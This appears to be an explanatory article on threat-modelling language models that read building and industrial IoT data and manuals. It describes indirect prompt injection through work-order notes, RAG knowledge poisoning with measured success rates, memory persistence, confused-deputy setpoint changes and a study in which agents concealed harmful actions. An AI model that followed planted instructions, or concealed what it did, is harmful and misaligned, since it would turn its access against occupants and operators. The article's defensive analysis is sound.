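# Threat models for language models that retrieve IoT sensor data and device documents in buildings, factories, clinics and vehicles

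## How language models come to read device data and manuals

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, and this training ends before anyone uses the model. A model may therefore contain a lot of information about air conditioning in general but none about a particular office's unit, such as its repair history or this morning's supply temperature. Anyone asking about that unit must supply the relevant text with the question. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer.

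Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to fill a language model's context. The system fetches text relevant to a query from a store called the knowledge base and gives it to the model with the query. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a team at Facebook, now Meta, introduced the design in 2020, and it caught on because it costs little and keeps up with new information. In a building or a factory, people write part of what the model reads, such as manuals, work orders and messages. The rest comes from the Internet of Things (IoT), physical devices with sensors or actuators that exchange data over a network. Their automatic readings and status messages are called telemetry.

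*LLM-based Question-Answer Framework for Sensor-driven HVAC System Interaction* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, JARVIS, from Yonsei University and LG Electronics. It lets residents and building managers ask about heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) in ordinary words. The researchers tested it on a year of readings from a large commercial installation.

### One question, from start to finish

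Suppose a building engineer types "why is the air handler on floor 3 alarming?" The air handler filters the floor's air, heats or cools it, and blows it through the ducts.

Before anyone asked the question, software had split the manuals, work orders and contracts into passages. A passage is a unit of stored text that the system can retrieve, such as a paragraph or a log entry. It should be short enough that its main point is clear but long enough to hold a complete thought. An embedding model then turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

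When the question arrives, the system embeds it too and measures how near each passage lies. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. The system sorts the passages by score and keeps the k highest, called the "top k". Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. The question is q = (2, 2, 1), an arrow of length 3.

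| Passage | Embedding p | q · p | Length of p | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual page on air-handler alarm codes | (2, 1, 2) | 8 | 3 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Work order for a filter change on floor 3 | (0, 3, 4) | 10 | 5 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| Lift inspection contract | (4, 0, −3) | 5 | 5 | 5/15 = 0.33 |

With k = 2, the model receives the manual page and the work order but not the lift contract. The formula has no term for who wrote a passage, when they wrote it, or whether it is true. Retrieval also ranks passages against one another, so a new passage that scored 0.80 would take second place and displace the genuine work order. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the first selection, or combine embeddings with keyword search, but neither addition checks authorship by itself.

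The alarm, though, is in the telemetry, which is usually stored in a database rather than among the passages. JARVIS retrieves it in stages. A first language model, which Lee and colleagues trained on HVAC examples, turns the question into structured instructions that specify the unit, quantity and hours. Rule-based code builds the database query from these instructions, and more code computes averages or finds the peak. A second language model then writes the reply from the result. The separate stages are justified because, when Lee and colleagues let a general-purpose model write database queries directly from everyday phrasing, fewer than 40% of the queries returned exactly the right data.

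Numeric device data is turned into sentences before a language model reads it. In one prompt, *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of models on industrial maintenance, gives the model a written description of an air handler and a list of conditions that held for two hours: the unit is running, the outside-air damper is open less than 15%, and a humidity value is not reporting. The model must then identify the most likely cause.

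Finally, the software assembles the context as one run of text, usually with the developer's standing instructions first, followed by the retrieved passages, the readings and the engineer's question. The model then either answers or calls a tool. To call a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format, and other software carries it out. The request might fetch another hour of readings or change a setpoint, the target temperature that the controller tries to hold.

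*Which Buildings Are Artificial Intelligence-Ready?* (Jung, 2026) measured how much an agent's answers depend on the model and how much on the data, using a simulated office. The building's data could support answers to 64% of a fixed set of operational questions, and the test agent answered 62%, so missing data limited the agent far more than the model did. The exception was naming a fault's cause, which is what the engineer wants to know. For most other questions the model added few errors of its own, which suggests that whoever controls the data largely controls the answer.

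### Four routes into the context

Similarity search is one of several ways text can reach the model, so a threat model that covers only the document store leaves out the others.

A database query selects rows by exact conditions, such as unit and hour, so it returns text planted in a matching row even if that text is unrelated to what the engineer asked. The query builder in JARVIS limits what the model can request, and Lee and colleagues point out that a security layer could vet each query before it runs. Neither measure checks the contents of the rows that the query returns.

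Tool calls bring in live content from devices and outside services. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) describes a home-energy agent tested with 120 queries on data from four real households, with simulated device commands. When the agent requests a meter reading, it receives the power in kilowatts and the meter's name and free-text description. An attacker who tampers with the number can only make the reading wrong, but the description could carry instructions to the model, so converting readings into text is itself an attack route.

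He and Jazizadeh's agent also has a memory. It picks out lasting preferences from conversation, such as that the household likes the air conditioning lower after ten at night, and saves them for later decisions. An attacker's text that enters the context once may therefore leave an entry in memory that shapes answers for months. This is an inference from the agent's design, as He and Jazizadeh did not set out to attack it.

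Larger systems combine these routes. Wang, Shen and Mehmani (2026), in *A Zero-Shot Multi-Agent Framework for Human-Building Interaction via Programmatic Reasoning*, tested one such design on data from more than 200 commercial buildings. A coordinating "Doorman" agent splits each question among other agents, some querying building data and others searching engineering manuals, then merges their replies. A sentence from a manual may reach the Doorman looking like another agent's conclusion, with no indication of its source.

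### Three attacks in the same building

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in data that a model will later read, so that it follows them as if its user had given them. For example, suppose a contractor closes the floor-3 work order with a line asking any AI assistant to end its reply with a reminder to water the lobby plants. When the engineer asks about the alarm, the model's reply gives a diagnosis and then the reminder about the plants.

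Knowledge poisoning means adding or altering passages so that the model retrieves false content and relies on it. For example, someone uploads a page to the manuals folder stating that the replacement filter has a blue frame, when the frame is green. When an engineer asks which filter to fetch, the assistant answers "the blue one". The page contains no instructions to the model. The attack works as long as the model retrieves the page and relies on it over any other information it has.

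False data injection means falsifying sensor readings, whether or not a language model reads them. If someone leaves a mug of hot tea beside the temperature sensor, the database records 27 °C in a room at 21 °C. The assistant then reports that the room is warm, and a wall display with no language model would show the same error.

These categories need different defences. Software that strips out hidden instructions would catch the note about the plants but miss the blue filter and the mug of tea. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that even if developers could separate instructions from data, false data could still mislead an agent, for example by supplying the wrong value for a tool to act on. Checking who uploaded a manual page helps with the filter but not the tea. The categories can overlap, since one planted passage may both state a falsehood and give an instruction.

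*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several indirect prompt injection attacks that researchers have demonstrated on deployed products. In one, text posted in a public Slack channel led Slack's assistant to leak information from private channels.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, named after the standard database language, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command before the user's text is added. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes both kinds of injection to a single channel carrying commands and data, and explains that the same fix does not work for prompts because natural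 language has no grammar that separates the two. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that inside a model there is "only ever 'next token'", and expects that developers may never fully remove the risk, only reduce it.

Developers label the parts of the context with special markers that show where the user's words begin and where a tool's output begins, and training teaches the model to give them different weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether several models keep these roles separate internally. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they then supplied text whose style and label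 disagreed, style had more influence, and text that sounded like a user's request registered as one even when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers found the least role confusion and 70% where they found the most.

Maintenance documents probably make this worse, because they consist largely of orders such as "close the valve", "reset the controller" and "replace the belt". Wang, Chen and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem when they designed a filter to strip injected instructions from data. Deleting every imperative sentence would also have deleted harmless to-do lists, so they trained the filter to take the user's task into account. On laboratory benchmarks, it cut the average rate at which the model followed planted instructions from over 40% to about 2%. They concede that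 the most sophisticated attacks may still get through, and the same figures may not hold for a library of repair manuals.

There is also a mathematical argument. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well any method could tell, from a model's internal representation alone, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest achievable error rate is

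½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when trusted and untrusted text look identical inside the model to 1 when they never overlap. At TV = 0.9, even the best method errs 5% of the time. Some overlap is certain at the model's input, because a word such as "should" gets the same embedding wherever it came from. Deeper in the network, where each word's representation has absorbed its surroundings, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than prove it.

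Their main theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It rules out any guarantee that a model processing trusted and untrusted text together will always make the same decisions about tools or refusals when someone re-encodes the untrusted text without changing its meaning. The note about the plants does change the meaning, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. The theorem also does not set a minimum failure rate. Designs that keep the two kinds of text in separate encoders fall outside the theorem, as do designs in which a separate program, not the model, authorises each tool call, so a guarantee could come from either.

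Models have become much harder to fool, but they are still not safe. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so it trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses that those tests no longer reveal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives results similar to or better than its predecessor's on every prompt-injection test it reports. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model, producing a harmful action that the model also concealed. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with a different mix of models and a different definition of success, found that attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. Such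 figures can help a builder choose a model, but they don't justify letting its output open a valve unchecked.

### What changes when the writers are machines

An office chatbot that reads email has the same weakness, and strangers can write to it too. Connected equipment differs partly in degree, first because many more sources write to the record. The installation behind JARVIS had 156 units sampled every minute for a year, or about 82 million sampling times, and no person composed or checked the entries. Lee and colleagues also found many blank values left by failed sensors, and a falsified reading is hard to spot among so many faults.

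Device documents also stay in use longer, because a twenty-year-old machine still needs its manual. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, describes buildings that are often decades old, repeatedly refitted and poorly documented. If only one document survives for a unit, there is little to check a false page against. The review also found that few designs check where their manuals, work orders and operator messages come from.

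A model's answers can also have physical effects. In one pilot in the review, a model proposed temperature settings in a real office for about seven and a half weeks, with people in the loop, and the reported energy saving was 47.9%. A bad answer in such a system can make a room cold or wear out a compressor. The evidence for live use remains thin. Four of the 66 studies reached the pilot stage, none reported sustained operation, and none gave a model unsupervised control over safety-critical equipment. But the review covers only peer-reviewed work indexed by March 2026 and leaves out vendors' products, so it probably understates how many such systems are in use.

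Agents built on language models take seconds to minutes per decision, which is too slow for the fastest control loops, so designers place them above those loops, where they adjust targets every few minutes. An engineer can check one such recommendation carefully, but doing so every few minutes through a night shift is much harder, and an alarm leaves even less time. Unless someone goes to look at the machine, the engineer may also be checking the advice against the same misleading work order and sensor readings that the agent used.

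## Mapping who can write what the model reads

Retrieval ranks passages without regard to who wrote them, so anyone building a threat model has to identify the writers separately. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that publishes free security advice, sets out four questions for any threat model. The first two are what the team is working on and what can go wrong. For a system that retrieves text, mapping who can write that text answers much of these two questions.

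For every source the model reads, the map records who can write to it, how the system authenticates the writer, how long the text persists, and what the model can do after reading it. The last entry matters because a false sentence does more damage in a system that can move a setpoint than in one that only answers questions. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 papers on attacks and defences, and treats the origin of a model's input, the provenance of its data and its access to resources as design choices. A builder who dislikes an entry on the map may therefore be able to change the design behind it.

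To map write access, an analyst can save several complete contexts from the running system, trace each piece of text back to its store, and then list every person and program that can write there. This is a better starting point than architecture diagrams, which usually show services rather than text. The list should include indirect writers. For example, a tenant may have no account on the work-order system but can still write to it if software turns tenants' emails into work orders.

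### A login does not vouch for the text

When a contractor signs in with a password and a code from a phone, then closes a work order with a note, the system has good evidence of whose account wrote the note. The note could still be false or contain instructions to the model, because the contractor may be dishonest or may have pasted in a paragraph from someone else's email.

Stappen, Turan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants*, infer the same gap from the design of Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a Google protocol through which AI agents exchange messages. A2A encrypts the connection and confirms which agent is calling, but leaves the receiving agent to check the content. Its text fields, descriptions and status messages accept any string. They also infer that predefined fields may be more dangerous than an obvious free-text box, because developers may skip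 the checks they would apply to a user's typing.

AppOmni, a security company, examined the AI agents in ServiceNow, a platform that businesses use to handle support tickets. Some of these agents read ticket fields that other people filled in. By default, an agent runs with the privileges of the user who started it, not those of the person who wrote the ticket text, so text from a junior employee could steer an agent with an administrator's privileges. ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risk (The Hacker News, 2025).

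Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an attacker tricks it into using privileges the attacker lacks. To spot this risk, the map has to record the privileges of each writer and the privileges the model holds when it reads each source. An attacker gains the privileges that the model has and the writer lacks.

### AgentHeLLM: drawing the routes as a graph

Stappen and colleagues, from BMW Group Research and the Technical University of Munich, built a framework called AgentHeLLM (Agent Hazard Exploration for LLM Assistants). They designed it for assistants in cars, but it can describe any system made up of actors and data sources. An actor takes in information and produces some, like a person, a model or an outside agent. A data source only stores information, like an inbox, a calendar or the model's memory. Four kinds of edge connect them:

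| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Read | An actor takes data from a data source |
| Write | An actor puts data into a data source |
| Communicate | An actor starts a conversation with another actor |
| Respond | An actor replies in a conversation that the other actor started |

An attacker can do less through a source that only responds to requests than through one that can also send data unprompted. For example, a weather service that can only respond cannot reach a building's assistant until the assistant requests a forecast.

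The framework then separates two paths through the graph. The poison path carries planted content from the attacker to the model or person it is meant to affect. The trigger path is the series of events that cause someone or something to read the content or act on it. In EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the poison was an email to the victim's inbox, and the trigger was any ordinary question that led Copilot to retrieve that email along with genuine documents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, points out that planted text may arrive hours or days before its trigger and out of the user's sight. An investigator who checks only the last few minutes before a strange action may therefore miss the cause.

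Each step along a poison path has up to three phases. Activation opens an edge that the attacker cannot yet use, for example by getting the assistant to contact an outside service so that the service can respond. The push, which every step needs, moves the content forward by writing, communicating or responding. Consumption gets the target to read content stored in a data source. If the target already checks that source automatically, the attacker does not need to do anything more.

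Activation and consumption may each need a trigger path of their own, built from the same four edges. Stappen and colleagues describe this as an attack within an attack, and they add up its cost:

Cost(step) = Cost(push) + Cost(activation) + Cost(consumption)

Suppose each action has a weight of 1 and a contractor leaves a note in a work order. The assistant will read the note only if someone asks about that unit, so the contractor phones the engineer, who then asks the assistant about it. The note adds 1, activation adds 0 because no channel needs opening, and the call and the question add 2, giving the step a total weight of 3. An open-source tool searches the graph for the poison path with the lowest total weight, and runs a second search for the shortest trigger path whenever a step needs one.

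These costs count actions but don't measure how hard each one is. Stappen and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every edge as equally exploitable, so typing into an open web form counts the same as getting past a well-defended model.

### Keeping the harm apart from the method

AgentHeLLM also separates what an attack would damage from how the attack works, a distinction it takes from ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Stappen and colleagues object to threat names such as "memory poisoning", which give a technique and a component but no victim. Someone who poisons a car assistant's memory might leak the driver's location, frighten the driver with false warnings or slant the assistant's recommendations. An engineer who has marked "memory poisoning" as covered may have considered only one of these harms.

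The framework lists seven things of value to a person, rather than components, and takes them from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The car examples below come from Stappen and colleagues, and the office examples are inferred from how such buildings work.

| Asset | Example in a car | Example in an office |
|---|---|---|
| Life and bodily health | The assistant bombards the driver with questions on a motorway | Ventilation stays low in a crowded room |
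| Mental and emotional well-being | A false warning that the engine is about to fail | A false alarm wakes the duty engineer every night |
| Privacy and personal data | A stored rule sends the car's location to an outsider | Occupancy readings reveal who works late |
| Knowledge, thought and belief | Recommendations favour one company's products | An engineer learns the wrong colour for a filter |
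| Material and economic resources | Heating or cooling drains the battery | Heating and cooling run all weekend |
| Reputation and dignity | The assistant announces a psychiatrist's appointment to colleagues | A report blames a named technician for a fault |
| Social relationships and trust | The assistant asks the driver's family for money | The assistant sends tenants a rude email in the manager's name |

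Stappen and colleagues centre their analysis on the main user and treat harm to other people as spreading from there. This approach works better when the main user is a driver than when it is a building engineer. In an office, the people who get cold have often never used the assistant, so a building's map should include occupants as victims in their own right.

Their criticism of existing lists is partly out of date. They count ten threats in OWASP's list for agents, and classify seven as methods, two as consequences and one as both. OWASP's December 2025 version has 17 threats and does not include "Sensitive Information Disclosure", their example of a consequence. But it still mixes different kinds of item. Memory poisoning is a method, "repudiation and untraceability" is a failure to keep adequate records, and "misaligned and deceptive behaviors" can arise with no attacker. OWASP's separate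 top ten for agents, reproduced in Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025), is also mixed, listing tool misuse alongside cascading failures.

The OWASP guide follows no particular methodology and advises readers to choose one that suits them. Its list is more useful for checking a finished map than for drawing one.

### Has anyone tested the framework?

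So far, AgentHeLLM is supported only by examples. Stappen and colleagues fit it to known vulnerabilities such as EchoLeak and leave validation on production systems to future work. The framework assumes a fixed architecture, so it does not cover agents that discover one another while running. Their paper is also inconsistent about scheduled reading. Its description of the tool includes an actor that polls for new email, but its list of limitations excludes that case. Anyone using the tool on a building should first check whether it handles polling, because building software does much of its reading on a schedule.

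In *CyberLLM*, Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026) reuse the seven assets and the graph in a security system for vehicles. They turn the graph into eight automatic checks, one of which flags any outside actor that can write to memory. In their experiment, the system found about 70% of 47 bugs planted in vehicle source code, but this result is not evidence for or against the graph.

*EvoRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, shows what validation could involve. It also separates where a risk enters from its effect. Twenty people with experience in security or agent development sorted 11 scenarios into its categories without seeing the intended labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.90 for entry points and 0.72 for effects. People can evidently apply those categories consistently, though the exercise could not reveal attacks that the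 categories leave out. A better test for AgentHeLLM would give two teams the same building, let only one use the framework, and count how many working attacks each team had predicted.

A path on the map is only a hypothesis until someone runs such a test. *AgentXploit* (2026) searches an agent's source code for routes from attacker-controlled data to sensitive operations, and it likewise treats the routes it finds as candidates that still need proof. Published experiments cover some of these routes better than others. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies of attacks on agents, all with released materials. Most tested attacks on a single agent through prompts, memory or tools, and fewer covered long-lasting attacks or attacks that work through a person.

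Two alternatives may suit some teams better. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) lists the entry points and the attacker's objectives, then pairs the compatible ones. This is quicker, but each pairing covers a single call to the model, so an attack that unfolds over weeks needs several pairings. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) draws a tree of attacks and defences for each goal and rates whole paths, which helps more with ranking threats than with discovering them. Whichever method a team picks, it should keep AgentHeLLM's distinction between poison and trigger, which takes no extra effort and reminds the team to ask what makes the model read a given piece of data.

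### Six attacker positions

An attacker's skill is hard to estimate, and AI tools keep changing how much skill an attack requires. Attackers are easier to define by what they can already access.

| Position | Access | What this person can write in an office building |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | No account and no right of entry | Emails to the help desk, and web pages that the model searches |
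| Occupant or patient | Presence in the building, and perhaps a basic account | Comfort complaints, and readings from a sensor within reach |
| Contractor | A limited account and access to equipment | Work-order notes, photographs and sensor names |
| Supplier | Products and documents that the site installs | Manuals, software updates and default device descriptions |
| Network intruder | Control of a device or account on the site's network | Readings, status messages and anything the stolen account can write |
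| Administrator | Authority to change the system itself | Almost everything, including the model's standing instructions |

The order is not a ranking. A supplier with no login at any site may still reach thousands of sites through one manual, while a contractor with a login may reach only one. One person can also hold several positions, such as a contractor who rents a desk in the building.

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) makes the common simplifying assumption that the attacker controls one input channel and cannot alter the model or the software around it. This fits the first three positions well, but it fails for a dishonest administrator or a supplier whose update changes the software itself.

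### A maintenance assistant in an office building

An invented office building has an assistant that reads manuals, work orders, sensor names and readings. During the day, it answers the engineer's questions and proposes setpoint changes, which the engineer approves or rejects. At two each morning, it reviews the new work orders and latest readings, and may then move a room's setpoint between 19 °C and 25 °C without the engineer's approval. Neubauer and colleagues' review of heating and ventilation systems defines four levels of responsibility, from a model that only advises to one that acts alone where safety is at stake. On that scale, this assistant only advises during the day and acts alone on low-stakes changes at night.

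Companies already sell this combination. Willow's building software draws on telemetry, documents and maintenance platforms, according to Climate Control News' *Willow live in 47 countries* (2026). Some of its agents create and assign work orders, and others act directly on equipment within limits set by each customer. Honeywell is piloting a platform with manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026). *Proptech Unicorn EliseAI Launches AI Agent Apollo* (Russo, 2026) describes an agent that assigns and completes work orders for property managers. None of these reports is about an attack, and the paths below are inferred from the invented design.

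| Source | Who can write to it | What the system checks | How long the text lasts | What the model can do after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals | Suppliers, and staff who upload files | The uploader's login, but not the original author | The life of the machine | Answer, or propose a setpoint |
| Work orders | Engineers, contractors, and occupants whose emails become work orders | A login, or only the sender's address for an email | Years | Answer or propose by day; change a setpoint at night |
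| Sensor names | Contractors who install sensors, and administrators | One login that all the installers share | Until someone renames the sensor | Answer or propose by day; change a setpoint at night |
| Readings | Sensors, people who can warm or cool them, and network intruders | The device's network address | One year | Answer or propose by day; change a setpoint at night |

The work-order row stands out, because it combines many writers with a model that can act while nobody is watching.

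**The contractor's note.** A contractor finishes a filter change on floor 3 and closes the work order with a note asking any AI assistant to set the meeting rooms to 19 °C. The poison path is short:

contractor writes the note → assistant reads it → assistant writes the setpoint → controller cools the rooms

AgentHeLLM has no special symbol for equipment, so the map shows the setpoint as a data source and the controller as an actor that reads it. The contractor already has an account, so the step needs no activation. The trigger path is the two o'clock run, which happens even if the contractor does nothing else. The contractor doesn't have permission to change setpoints but the assistant does, which makes the assistant a confused deputy.

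For the path to work, the nightly run must include closing notes, the model must follow the request, and the setpoint tool must accept it. The tool will accept the request for 19 °C because it is within the allowed range; it would have rejected 15 °C. A tester can check the other two conditions. If the path works, the meeting rooms are cold by morning and the building has wasted some energy.

Someone who can edit a supplier's download page replaces an air handler's manual with a version that gives the normal supply temperature as 16 °C instead of 13 °C. An employee, unaware of the change, downloads the file and uploads it to the manuals folder. Months later the unit raises an alarm, and the engineer asks the assistant about it. The assistant retrieves the altered page of the manual and proposes raising the supply temperature to 16 °C. The engineer checks the manual, sees the same figure and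 approves the change.

attacker writes the manual → employee reads it → employee writes it to the folder → assistant reads it → assistant responds to the engineer → engineer approves → assistant writes the setpoint → controller warms the air

An attacker without an account in the building can still carry out knowledge poisoning if an employee uploads the attacker's file. The employee's login is genuine, but it proves only who uploaded the file.

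The attack requires an alarm and then a question to the assistant, and the attacker may have to wait a long time for both. An attacker who does not want to wait could try to cause an alarm, perhaps by getting someone inside to warm a sensor, but the map would need a separate row of writers and edges for that. The attack also depends on the assistant retrieving the false page and preferring it to any other source, and the map cannot show whether this will happen.

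### Sources that the map leaves out

The table covers the four sources the designers would name if asked. A real assistant of this kind probably reads several more.

Memory is the easiest to miss, because no person writes to it directly. Suppose that during the nightly run the assistant reads the contractor's work order and saves a note that people on floor 3 prefer their meeting rooms at 19 °C. The engineer finds the work order the next day and deletes it, but the rooms are cold again on Thursday because the note is still in memory. The log lists the assistant as the note's author. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* treats this as a separate kind of attack, which can also plant a forged authorisation. AgentHeLLM can represent it as a path from the attacker to the assistant, into memory and back to the assistant, but only if someone has included memory in the graph.

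File metadata is harder to see. A manual has a file name, a title, an author field and perhaps hidden comments. Someone who reads the pages on screen may approve them without opening the file's properties. If the software that splits manuals into passages attaches the title to each one, an altered title enters the context with every passage the assistant retrieves from that manual. Photographs attached to work orders can also carry captions and descriptions in their metadata.

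The assistant's own stored outputs cause a subtler mistake. Agents that write work orders already appear in trade-press demonstrations. ACHR News describes one in which an agent called Aria diagnosed an underperforming rooftop unit and generated the work order. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) presents an agent that processes work orders automatically, using live data to produce priorities and recommendations. In the invented building, suppose a tenant emails to say that the engineer has agreed to 19 °C in the meeting rooms, and the assistant turns the email into a work order. When the assistant reads the work order that night, the tenant's unverified claim looks like part of the building's maintenance record, with the assistant as its author.

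Climate Control News reports that Willow checks whether an action achieved its goal and feeds the result back into the platform. Willow also lets agents built elsewhere use its building information, with the customer controlling access. Such feedback can make a system more accurate, but each loop is another place where the record of who made a claim can be lost. The map should therefore list every output any component may read later, and assign it the same writers as the text in the model's context when it was produced. The tenant is then listed as a writer of the assistant's work order, even though the tenant never logged in.

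## When a planted passage is retrieved and changes the answer

The altered air-handler manual in the office building can do harm only if the assistant retrieves the false page and then answers with its 16 °C instead of the genuine 13 °C.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) states these requirements as two conditions. The retrieval condition is that a planted passage ranks among the top k for the question. The generation condition is that the passage leads the model to the attacker's answer once it is in the context. The conditions can conflict, because a passage that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer, while a persuasive false claim may not resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each passage in two parts, one for each condition.

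Their main laboratory test used Natural Questions, a public set of questions with a knowledge base of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. They added five planted passages for each of 100 questions, and the system retrieved five passages per question. In the full attack, the attacker knew the questions in advance but had no access to the language model or to the retriever, the component that ranks passages. Simpler attacks that neglected one of the conditions did worse:

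| What the attacker planted | Planted share of the retrieved passages | Questions that got the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself, with no answer | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless characters tuned to match many questions | 99% | 1% |
| Text tuned only to force the answer | 0% | 2% |
| A false claim with nothing added to match the question | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts together | 96% | 97% |

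A test that counted only retrieval would have rated the first row as the most dangerous attack, although it changed almost nothing.

The full attack succeeded between 88% and 99% of the time across eight language models and three question sets. The attack planted five passages and the system retrieved five, nearly all of them planted. The size of the collection therefore hardly mattered, though the result is usually summarized as five passages among millions working about 90% of the time. The experiment does not show how often one false passage would change the answer if it were retrieved with four genuine ones.

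### When genuine passages compete

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack with a different language model, and it succeeded 62% of the time instead of 97%. When they added a moderate number of extra passages containing the correct answers, success fell to 11%, and with a large number it fell to 3%. In the original collection, the system had found only one correct passage for most questions. The attack therefore depended much more on how few passages answered each question than on the size of the knowledge base. They also tested ten language models and found none immune, though all ten are now at least a year old.

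The number of planted passages also matters. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) attacked an undefended system that retrieved 50 passages at a time. One planted passage never succeeded, while five succeeded 66% of the time. Yet in *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) reached success rates of 61% to 91% with one planted passage per question. They wrote passages that present the real answer as outdated and the false one as its correction. Their planted passages also faced less competition from genuine ones, because the system retrieved only five passages at a time and the Natural Questions index held only 115 to 127 genuine passages.

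In that tiny index, all five attacks that Lu and colleagues compared got planted text into the context for every question, but their success rates ranged from 30% to 91%. An attack that ranked a planted passage first more often did not necessarily change more answers. PoisonedRAG got a planted passage ranked first for 90% of questions but changed at most 46% of the answers, while ToxicRAG did so for only 47% of questions and changed at least 86% of the answers. The gap is large, though the exact figures may not carry over because these are single runs on small models.

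A false correction is a particular worry for device documents because manufacturers do issue revised manuals. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis on UK building regulations, is the nearest test to a building's own library. It planted false values in a base of 850 passages. The system retrieved planted text every time, even with only one planted passage per question. With five per question, it gave the attacker's value for 33 of 150 questions (22%).

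The thesis's figure is probably lower partly because the system could pass 20 passages to the model, which left room for the genuine rule, and partly because an answer that included the correct value did not count as a successful attack. A reader would still have had trouble spotting the bad answers, because accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points under attack while the share of strongly confident answers fell by only 4.3. In a smaller trial with invented amendment notices, the system repeated the notice in all 18 answers, often alongside the correct value.

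### Aiming at one question or at many

All of these attackers chose their questions in advance. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes such targeted attacks from universal passages, which attackers design to be retrieved for questions they have not seen. While a targeted passage can be very close to one question, a universal passage has to be fairly close to many and contain something that affects each answer.

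That second requirement is hard to meet with a false fact, because the colour of a filter matters only to someone asking about filters. Zou and colleagues' comparison included a universal attack made of meaningless characters, which filled the context without changing the answers. Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks meant to make a system refuse any question that contained a chosen phrase. On Natural Questions, these succeeded 99%, 35% and 0% of the time. After the moderate addition of correct passages, none succeeded more than 5% of the time.

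An attacker in a building may not need a universal passage, because maintenance questions repeat and a printed list of alarm codes reveals much of what an engineer will ask. This is an inference, and questions are harder to predict in a conversation. Zhang and colleagues found poisoning less effective when the system rewrote each question using the earlier ones.

Orders suit a universal attack better than facts do, because an order to a whole fleet can bear on almost any command.

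### Sixty rules for robots guarding gates

In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (July 2026), Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues tested such an order on a simulated network of military robots and sensors. A robot, two ground vehicles and three drones guard a set of gates. When an operator types a command, the system retrieves three rules from a base of 60, adds the machines' latest telemetry, and asks a language model to give each machine a task. The rules are divided equally among workflow, when to engage a target, and what the machines can do.

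The attacker adds one rule that sends every machine to the north gate. The rule uses vocabulary from all three groups so that it lies fairly close to many different commands. It was 1 of 61 rules in the base (1.6%), but it reached the context for 17 of 20 test commands (85%).

Solanki and colleagues give the similarity scores for two of the commands:

| Rank | "Secure all the gates" | "Unknown vehicle approaching west gate" |
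|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted rule: 0.8436 | Respond to commands within 10 seconds: 0.8521 |
| 2 | Keep a machine at every gate: 0.8315 | Identify unknown vehicles: 0.8390 |
| 3 | Check the other gates after an incident: 0.8215 | Planted rule: 0.8310 |

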